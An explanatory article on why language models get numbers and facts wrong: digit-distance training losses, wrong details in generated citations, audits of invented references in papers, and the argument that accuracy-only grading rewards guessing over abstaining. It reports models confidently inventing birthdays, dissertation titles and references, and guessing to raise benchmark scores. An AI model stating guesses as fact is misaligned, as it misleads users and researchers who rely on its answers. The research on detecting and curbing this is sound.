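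total loss = cross-entropy + 0.3 × number loss

With the distance loss, the first two cases then cost 0.84 and 1.44.

Any loss of this kind can favour a near miss when the model can't work out the digit. Suppose the model's best estimate is that the digit is 1 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.2 and 9 with probability 0.4. Answering 5 is wrong 80% of the time but off by only 3.2 on average, compared with 4 for answering 1 or 9. On its own, the distance loss would push all the probability onto 5, the least likely of the three. Cross-entropy mostly prevents this. When the distance loss is added with a weight of 0.3, the probability of 5 that minimises the total loss rises only from 20% to about 24%.

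A more practical problem is that the loss looks at each digit separately. If the answer is 2,000 and the model writes 1,999, its digits are off by 1, 9, 9 and 9, a total of 28. If it writes 3,000, the total is 1. Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, address this with the Numerical Token Integrity Loss, or NTIL, which also compares whole numbers:

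NTIL = Σ wᵢDᵢ + α |X − Y| / max(X, Y) + β log(max(X, Y) / min(X, Y))

Dᵢ is the distance loss on digit i, and the weight wᵢ = (1 + σ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ makes the leading digits of an n-digit number count more. X is the number the model predicts and Y is the correct one. The second term measures relative error, and the third grows with the difference in order of magnitude. The developer chooses α, β and σ. If the target is 0.98, cross-entropy can be lower for 1.98 than for 1.01, because three of the four tokens in 1.98 match the target. The relative error is 0.51 for 1.98 and 0.03 for 1.01, so the second term penalizes 1.98 more.

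Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, drop numerical distance altogether. They argue that digits in ordinary text are often labels, as in addresses and serial numbers, and that models don't store them in numerical order. In one Qwen model, the internal representation of 0 was close to that of 8 and not closest to that of 1. Their Digit Entropy Loss is

DEL = cross-entropy + α Σ u pⱼBⱼ

where Bⱼ is −log sⱼ for the correct digit and −log(1 − sⱼ) for every other digit. The number sⱼ is a separate yes-or-no probability that the digit is j, computed from the same raw score as pⱼ. The penalty pushes the model to be certain of the right digit, but it doesn't matter whether a wrong one is near or far. The weight u depends on the digit's place in the number: 1 for units, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds and slightly less than 1 for decimals.

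### More exact answers, or only smaller errors?

In the main test by Zausinger and colleagues, the distance loss raised exact-match accuracy on a large set of maths questions from 64% to 75%. On harder questions than those in training, accuracy rose from 37% to 43%. But the researchers had also given each digit its own token. When they separated the two changes in a smaller model, digit tokens alone raised accuracy from 34% to 45%, and adding the distance loss gave 43%, a difference within the variation between runs. Much of the gain in the main test may therefore come from the digit tokens.

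In another of their tests, the model predicted a score for how funny people had found a joke. The distance loss and digit tokens reduced the mean squared error from 4.03 to 3.27, but the share of exactly correct scores stayed at 30%. For multiplication, their main comparison uses the average percentage error, which fell from 0.35% to 0.21% in a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM. That is a real improvement, but a ten-digit product can be off by far less than 0.21% and still be wrong.

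NTIL raised exact accuracy on arithmetic slightly. In tests by Fei and colleagues, the gain over cross-entropy ranged from zero to 2.6 percentage points across five models. The gain was up to 11 points on reading the time from pictures of clocks.

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, found the same split when they compared several of these losses on the same models. These are their results for the distance variant of the Number Token Loss:

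| Model | Task | Exact, cross-entropy | Exact, with distance loss | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, with distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic | 43.4% | 44.8% | 3.38 | 3.56 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic | 51.8% | 52.1% | 2.62 | 2.92 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Arithmetic | 61.9% | 60.0% | 2.07 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Arithmetic | 70.0% | 67.0% | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Clocks | 46.4% | 68.7% | 87 min | 58 min |
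| Ministral 3 3B | Clocks | 82.4% | 89.2% | 37 min | 25 min |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Clocks | 65.7% | 76.0% | 59 min | 41 min |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Clocks | 71.8% | 79.8% | 47 min | 33 min |

On clocks, exact accuracy and average error improved for every model. On arithmetic, exact accuracy barely rose in the two smaller models and fell in the two larger ones, and average error got worse in all four. A slightly misread minute hand gives a nearby time, so distance is a useful hint. An error in one step of a calculation has no such simple relation to the digit it changes.

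Even where these losses help, treating nearby digits as similar may not be the main reason. Zuo and colleagues designed their own loss of this kind, then shuffled the values so that it might treat 3 as a neighbour of 8. On clocks, the simplest version of the loss raised one model's accuracy from 46.4% to 68.6%, and with shuffled values it still reached 68.0%. On grade-school word problems, about half of the two-point gain remained after shuffling. Most of the benefit on clocks apparently came from putting extra weight on number tokens.

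The results of Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Averaged over seven sets of maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.9% with cross-entropy, 53.8% with the Number Token Loss and 55.1% with the basic form of DEL. Adding the distance term back to DEL lowered the score to 54.3%. On word problems alone, the full version of DEL raised exact accuracy from 54.0% to 57.0% and also reduced the average error, although it ignores distance. The Number Token Loss raised accuracy to 55.1% but increased the average error. Differences of about a percentage point may be partly due to chance, and all of these gains are far smaller than the rise from 1% to 99% that Bai and colleagues got by training on the running total.

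Distance losses make more sense when a close answer is still useful. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, got better numerical forecasts by adding the Number Token Loss to ordinary fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues warn that the assumption behind such losses may fail when a number serves as an identifier. If a paper is in volume 36 of a journal, citing volume 35 is no better than citing volume 12.

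## References to real papers with wrong details

A reference to a scientific paper includes the title, authors, year, venue (a journal or conference), volume, pages and DOI (a permanent code for the publication). A model can get some of these details right and others wrong.

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, to suggest papers on 20 topics in computer science. One suggestion was a well-known paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers:

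| Field | Model's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks | the same |
| Authors | Lewis and 6 others | Lewis and 11 others |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Venue | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems |
| Volume | 11 | 33 |
| Pages | 945–963 | 9459–9474 |

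The model listed only seven of the paper's twelve authors. Anyone who searches for the title will find the paper at once, and may not check the rest of the reference.

Wrong details can also agree with one another. Another paper, on Switch Transformers, appeared in a 2022 journal volume, but the model cited it as being in volume 36 of the same conference proceedings, dated 2023. Volume 33 came out in 2020, so 36 is the right volume for 2023. The format Niimi requested put the year before the title and venue, so the model had already written 2023 when it wrote the volume number.

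### Why a model recalls some details better than others

Niimi collected 100 references from the model, five per topic, with web search off, and checked them by hand against Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

GPT-4.1's training text isn't public, so Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough guide to how often its details appear there. For the real papers, a program measured how similar the model's reference was to the correct one, with 1 meaning practically identical. The best-fitting line was

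similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

which gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The measure is generous to near misses, though. One reference with invented co-authors and the wrong venue, volume and pages still scored 0.798.

Niimi then graded seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong references. The correlation between citation count and accuracy was 0.60 for the title, 0.57 for the co-authors, 0.50 for the first author, 0.37 for the venue, 0.31 for the pages, 0.25 for the volume and 0.04 for the year. Co-authors and venues were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

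The proposed explanation is that some fields appear in the training data far more often than others. Titles and first authors turn up in blogs, lectures and discussions, while volumes and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. If a detail appears often enough, the correct next token is by far the most probable. Otherwise the probability is spread over values that are typical in that position, and the model writes one of those, such as a journal that often publishes on the topic. (A separate theory, discussed with unknown dates, covers facts that appear only once in training.) Niimi suggests that the year usually comes from a rough estimate of when research on the topic was most active. Nobody examined GPT-4.1's internals to confirm this.

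The result for the year is weaker than it looks. Niimi's prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample reference dated 2023, so the model may often have taken the year from there. It gave 2023 in the study's four main examples of errors, though it dated another partly wrong reference 2022. The analysis also leaves out the 15 fully correct references, some to very highly cited papers, which probably lowers the correlation.

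Niimi also concludes that the model reproduces references almost word for word once a paper has about 1,200 citations. That figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, and some references to papers with more citations still contain errors. The retrieval paper, for example, had 12,218 citations. Half of the 100 references had citation counts above 818, yet only 15 were fully correct.

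Fame can cause errors when several papers resemble each other. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. The model gave the right authors but a survey-like title that belongs to neither paper.

### Errors that remain with web search

The correct details are usually online, so models that can search the web should get them right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The models searched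 the web for 97.4% of the entries.

They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. An entry had just over eight gradable fields on average, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of entries would be fully right. The actual share is higher because errors cluster in the entries for obscure and new papers. (In multiplication, clustering had the opposite effect, because the errors fell on the same few digits in nearly every answer.)

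| Field | Highly cited papers | Little-cited papers | New papers (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |

More fields were missing (10.1%) than had a wrong or only partly right value (6.3%). The title scores are low mainly because of small formatting differences, since the prompt already contained the title.

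Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. The drop in accuracy from highly cited to new papers fits this explanation, but new papers may also be harder to find. The search tools don't show where each detail came from.

Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 65% had only one or two faulty fields. In 14 entries, at least three fields came from a different paper. For example, when the researchers asked for a 2016 paper on relapse after surgery for a cancer of the urinary tract, GPT-5 returned another 2016 paper on the same disease by the same first author. The journal, volume and pages all matched that other paper.

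### Neurons linked to wrong fields

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors inside a model. They first had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 topics in computer science. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 53.5% of DOIs, 40.6% of years, 40.2% of titles, 38.6% of venues and 13.1% of author lists right when it had to list 15 references at a time. Only 8.0% of its references were right in every field. Across the models, the first two references in a list were more accurate than the later ones.

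The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether a field is wrong. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong example above a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. In this model, then, the internal signs of a wrong year differ from those of a wrong author. Probes trained on a Mistral model did noticeably better on other fields.

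The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and selected those that consistently contributed more when a field was wrong. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they selected between 30 (for the DOI) and 224 (for the title). They then switched off each field's neurons, or multiplied their activity by four, and had the model write new references. As a control, they switched off randomly chosen neurons.

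| Field | Unchanged | Field's neurons off | Field's neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons clearly did damage, and not only to the intended field. Amplifying the title neurons to four times their normal activity reduced author accuracy to zero. The researchers report no test of amplifying random neurons, so part of the effect may come from strong interference of any kind.

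Switching off the neurons made titles and authors more accurate but years and venues less accurate. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references and could be due to chance. The results look better compared with the random control, which lowered accuracy in every field, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). These neurons may contribute to the errors, but switching them off is not yet a useful remedy.

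### Which field is the worst?

The studies differ on which field of a reference is least accurate. Chen and colleagues find that it is the author field. Rao and Callison-Burch find that authors are among the most accurate fields, at 91.1%, and that the issue number is the least accurate, at 72.0%. Niimi finds that a paper's fame helps least with the year, but this doesn't mean the year is the least accurate field.

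Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked for and how they graded it. Rao and Callison-Burch named the first author in the prompt and checked only that surname. When they required every author's surname, accuracy fell to 79.6%. About a third of the entries that failed only the stricter test left out authors. Chen and colleagues gave the models only a topic, allowed no search, and included invented papers in their scores. They didn't grade volumes, issue numbers or pages, so none of these could rank last for accuracy.

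A complete author list counts as correct only if every name is right, so a small chance of error on each name adds up over the list, as it does over the digits of a long number.

The share of invented papers varies even more. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that 55.4% of 24,518 references were invented. Of those it could match to a real paper, 48.3% were correct in every bibliographic field. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), only 3% of 641 references from mid-2025 models were invented, but 64% cited real papers with a wrong detail. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches extensively before answering, invented none and got 78% completely right.

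More recent tools still make this kind of mistake. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented papers in five scored searches by AI tools, but did find wrong titles and page numbers. One search excluded from scoring did produce an invented article. These tests differ too much to show a trend, but wrong details can persist after invented papers have become rare.

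### How many invented references reach the literature

Invented papers are easier to count than wrong details, because a program can search for a title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in two large indexes, then tried Google Scholar for any titles they couldn't find there.

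A title without a match may be invented, but it may also contain a formatting error or belong to an obscure publication. Such cases existed before language models, so the researchers used the rate up to late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, an estimated 0.4% of references are invented.

By August 2025 the excess in the share of unmatched titles was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year and that nothing else raised the share of unmatched titles. In support of the second assumption, they found a larger excess in fields where more authors seem to write with language models.

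The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found far fewer invented references, 4,046 among the 97.1 million in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for that archive in August 2025 alone. By the end of 2025, the rate in the *Lancet* audit had risen to 51.3 per 10,000 papers. At about 39 references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, or roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Both teams looked for references whose titles could not be found, so the gap may come from how they handled doubtful cases. The rise, which both audits found, is therefore much more certain than the exact figure of 146,932.

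Neither audit measures near misses. The retrieval paper with the wrong year, venue and pages would pass both, because its title exists.

### Looking references up in a database

The most effective remedy is to take the details from a database instead of the model's memory. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a program that takes a DOI, web address or title and returns the publisher's record. In the first of two tests, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while writing an entry. This raised the share of correct fields from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

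In the second, all three models wrote their entries as before. The program then fetched the record and checked that the title roughly matched, and the model revised its entry. Correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the lookup started from the web address or DOI in the researchers' own data, which someone who knows only a title wouldn't have. The answer key also came largely from the same service as the records. But in the three subjects where the researchers had checked the key against independent databases, the gain was slightly larger than overall.

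More than a fifth of the entries still had an error or a gap. Some papers weren't in the databases. When the models called the program themselves, 11.1% of all lookups and 14.7% of those for new papers found nothing. Revision fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with one or two faulty fields, but only 2 of the 14 that described a different paper.

Models also fail to copy what they have retrieved, much as they sometimes ignore a calculator's result. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test by Szeider on 104 computer-science papers, in which web search alone produced a perfect entry 28.2% of the time. Exporting the record directly from a database raised this to 82.7%. When the model rewrote the database record, it dropped the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. Having a program copy the fields is safer.

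Lookup can also check references that are already written. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a system that searches for each reference and passes it only if every field matches the record it finds, with some tolerance for differences between preprints and published versions. On references from real manuscripts, it wrongly passed 4.9% of the 467 faulty ones and wrongly failed 5.2% of the 2,889 correct ones. GPT-5.2 wrongly passed 21.6% of the faulty references and wrongly failed 47.7% of the correct ones, although it failed no correct references on a test set where the faulty ones were artificially altered.

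Even a false-fail rate of 5.2% creates a lot of work when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references are faulty, the system would catch nine or ten of them but also reject about 51 correct ones, so a person would still have to check each rejection.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Searching for a title there can now seem to confirm a paper that doesn't exist.

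## Unknown dates and grading that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The paper also reports asking three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). All three made up a title without searching the web. ChatGPT named the right university and was one year off, while DeepSeek gave Harvard in 2005 and Llama gave MIT in 2007.

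An invented birthday resembles the true one only in form, but nothing about "15 June" tells a reader that it is a guess.

The explanation Kalai and colleagues give has two parts. Pretraining leads a model to state some facts it has never seen, even if all its training text is true. Later, tests that count only right answers give developers little reason to train the habit out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restate the argument and add tests of newer models. (A hallucination, in their sense, is a plausible statement that is false.)

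### From checking statements to writing them

A language model can act as a fact checker because it assigns a probability to every statement. The checker accepts a statement if its probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The proof shows that a model that does badly as a checker must also write false statements.

Take every sentence that gives one of 100 people a birthday, with 365 possible dates for each person. V is the set of valid sentences and E is the set of errors, so their sizes, |V| and |E|, are 100 and 36,400. The checker accepts any sentence with a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test consists of true sentences, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half consists of random sentences from E. Then

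err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a false sentence, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the checker gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted sentences and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose the model has learned the birthdays of 80 of the people and knows nothing about the other 20. It writes about everyone equally often. For the 20, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, which gives each sentence a probability of 1/36,500. That is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the checker rejects all of these sentences, including the 20 true ones. They are a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The accepted sentences are the 80 known birthdays, which have a total probability of 0.8 in both the model and the text,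 so δ is 0. The bound is therefore

2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model actually writes a false birthday with probability 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact here.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. A false pass is an error that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates a false pass more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

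If false fails make up a share f of the test, they make up 2f of the training text, because only half the test comes from that text. A model that matches the text must then put 2f of its probability on sentences the checker rejects. Each rejected sentence has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid sentences can account for very little of that 2f, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must fall on errors.

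Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted sentences had a total probability of 0.9 in the model but only 0.8 in the text, scaling all their model probabilities down a little would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training would push the two totals together.

The model could also say "I don't know" about the 20 people, which counts as a valid reply and brings err down to zero. The bound permits this because δ rises to 0.2, the probability the model now gives to "I don't know", which never appears in the training text. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid errors, but a model that matches its training text will state facts it has no way of knowing.

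### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text, though nobody can list them. For example, if 20 of the 100 birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out replies of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

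err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. They summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This leaves out the correction terms. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 18%, but with one million it is only about 8%.

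The errors in the proof fall on facts that never appear in the training text. The singleton rate is based on facts that appear once, which a model could memorize, and it only estimates how common the missing facts are. The text repeats a country's capital so often that models rarely get it wrong.

References don't fit this pattern well. Few titles of papers should be singletons, because they appear in so many places, and yet models often get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database does. (The singleton argument may still apply to volumes and page numbers, which are much rarer.)

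### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how far training filters out mistakes by itself. He trained small models on text in which each maths problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total they gave all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

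When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model's preference for the correct solution was 59%. When they all followed one false rule, it was 48.8%, which is effectively no preference. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. The result also depends on the kind of mistake, since the correct solution was slightly preferred over another false rule that made only the first multiplication in a problem wrong. In general, a model that learns to match its text will also learn the text's systematic mistakes.

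The theory also treats all errors the same, so a birthday that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by six months, which is the right standard when a question calls for an exact answer.

Finally, the theorem applies to models that match their training text, which are mostly models that have just been pretrained. Post-training breaks this match. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training could also break the match by teaching the model to abstain. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood.

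### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing always scores better on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, has a higher average score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but possibly less than it gives to an answer with factual errors.

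Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how grading by accuracy rewards guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% of questions right against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and declined to answer only 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined 63.2%.

The researchers then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate jumped to 76.7%. It answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, so about nine in ten of the added answers were wrong.

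### A penalty that sets the threshold

Exams have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

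L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle one as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) These are the expected scores for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
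| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third.

Penalties of this kind are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that test writers should state the penalty in the question itself. They call this an open rubric and argue that existing benchmarks should adopt it, since developers give little attention to special tests for hallucination. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and its score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to suit the penalty.

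### How often leading models answer and err

In February 2026, the researchers ran SimpleQA on four models that were then among the strongest. They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. The rates of wrong answers and abstentions below follow from their published scores, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
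|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the best models of late 2026 probably have lower error rates. SimpleQA's questions are also about obscure facts, and models make far fewer errors on ordinary questions.

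The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For Grok 4, it cut wrong answers by 32 percentage points and right answers by 13. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, that is a clear improvement, but on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the more reliable version would score 36% instead of 49%.

Telling the models about the penalty helped them adjust, but they still overestimated how often they were right. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

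### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the penalty into training instead. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at the same confidence but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

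If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. It then equals p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence lacks this second property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with the correct confidence of 0.5. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would score 0.

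Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The calibration error in the table below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, across groups of answers with similar confidence.

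| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other test sets | Calibration error, six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

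The confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. It reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths problems, but the error remained large, at 0.21, on unfamiliar kinds of question.

The model with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which implies that it stated near-certainty in every answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because this model never had to state its confidence during training.

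Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence has no calibration error, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to hold back. After training with the confidence term, the model gave a right HotpotQA answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A developer who hid all answers below some confidence threshold would therefore remove many right answers and leave many wrong ones.

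### Does grading explain the guessing?

Benchmark scores can shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the link direct, because it trains models on the same right-or-wrong rule. Results from Damani and colleagues partly support this. The ordinary reward raised calibration error on the six other test sets from 0.40 to 0.46, but on HotpotQA itself the error fell, mainly because the model got more answers right.

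The theory has more trouble explaining why models differ so much in how often they guess. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1%, although their developers face the same leaderboards. The incentive to guess is real, but it evidently doesn't determine how much a given model guesses.

Web search reduces errors, but it can't find answers to some questions, such as the date of a person's unpublished birthday. A right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess on those questions.

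Kalai and colleagues also raise a problem with their own proposal. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that handles stated penalties well might still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Right answers that come second

Abstaining makes sense when a model doesn't have the answer, but sometimes the model nearly has it. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) studied four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,256 facts such as Aníbal Ponce's country of citizenship (Argentina). The 62 possible answers were all countries, cities, languages or sports.

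Rana calls a wrong answer to an open question a "near miss" if the model picks the right answer when shown four options, no matter how close the two answers are. For example, "Chile" instead of "Argentina" would be a near miss if the model then chose Argentina in at least three of four orderings of the options.

By this definition, near misses made up 52% to 60% of the wrong answers from the three larger models and 6% of those from the smallest. Random choices would pass the test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model's 6% is weak evidence of near misses. The other figures may also be somewhat too high, because a model that picked the same arbitrary option in every ordering would pass a quarter of the time.

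Rana also recorded each model's internal state, the activations from which it produces its answer, after every layer of the network. Averaging the states for all questions to which a model gave the same answer gives a typical state for that answer. Between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model, a question's state jumps towards the typical state for the answer the model is about to give. For near misses, the right answer's typical state was already the nearest or second nearest at this point, while for other wrong answers it was usually fourth to eighth nearest.

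Shifting the model's internal state late in the network, from the typical position for the wrong answer to the typical position for the right one, made the model give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases. Random shifts of the same size did so in 2% to 4%. Shifts towards a randomly chosen third answer made the model give that answer almost as often, so the method can steer the model to whatever answer the researcher picks but can't be used to find out which answer is true.

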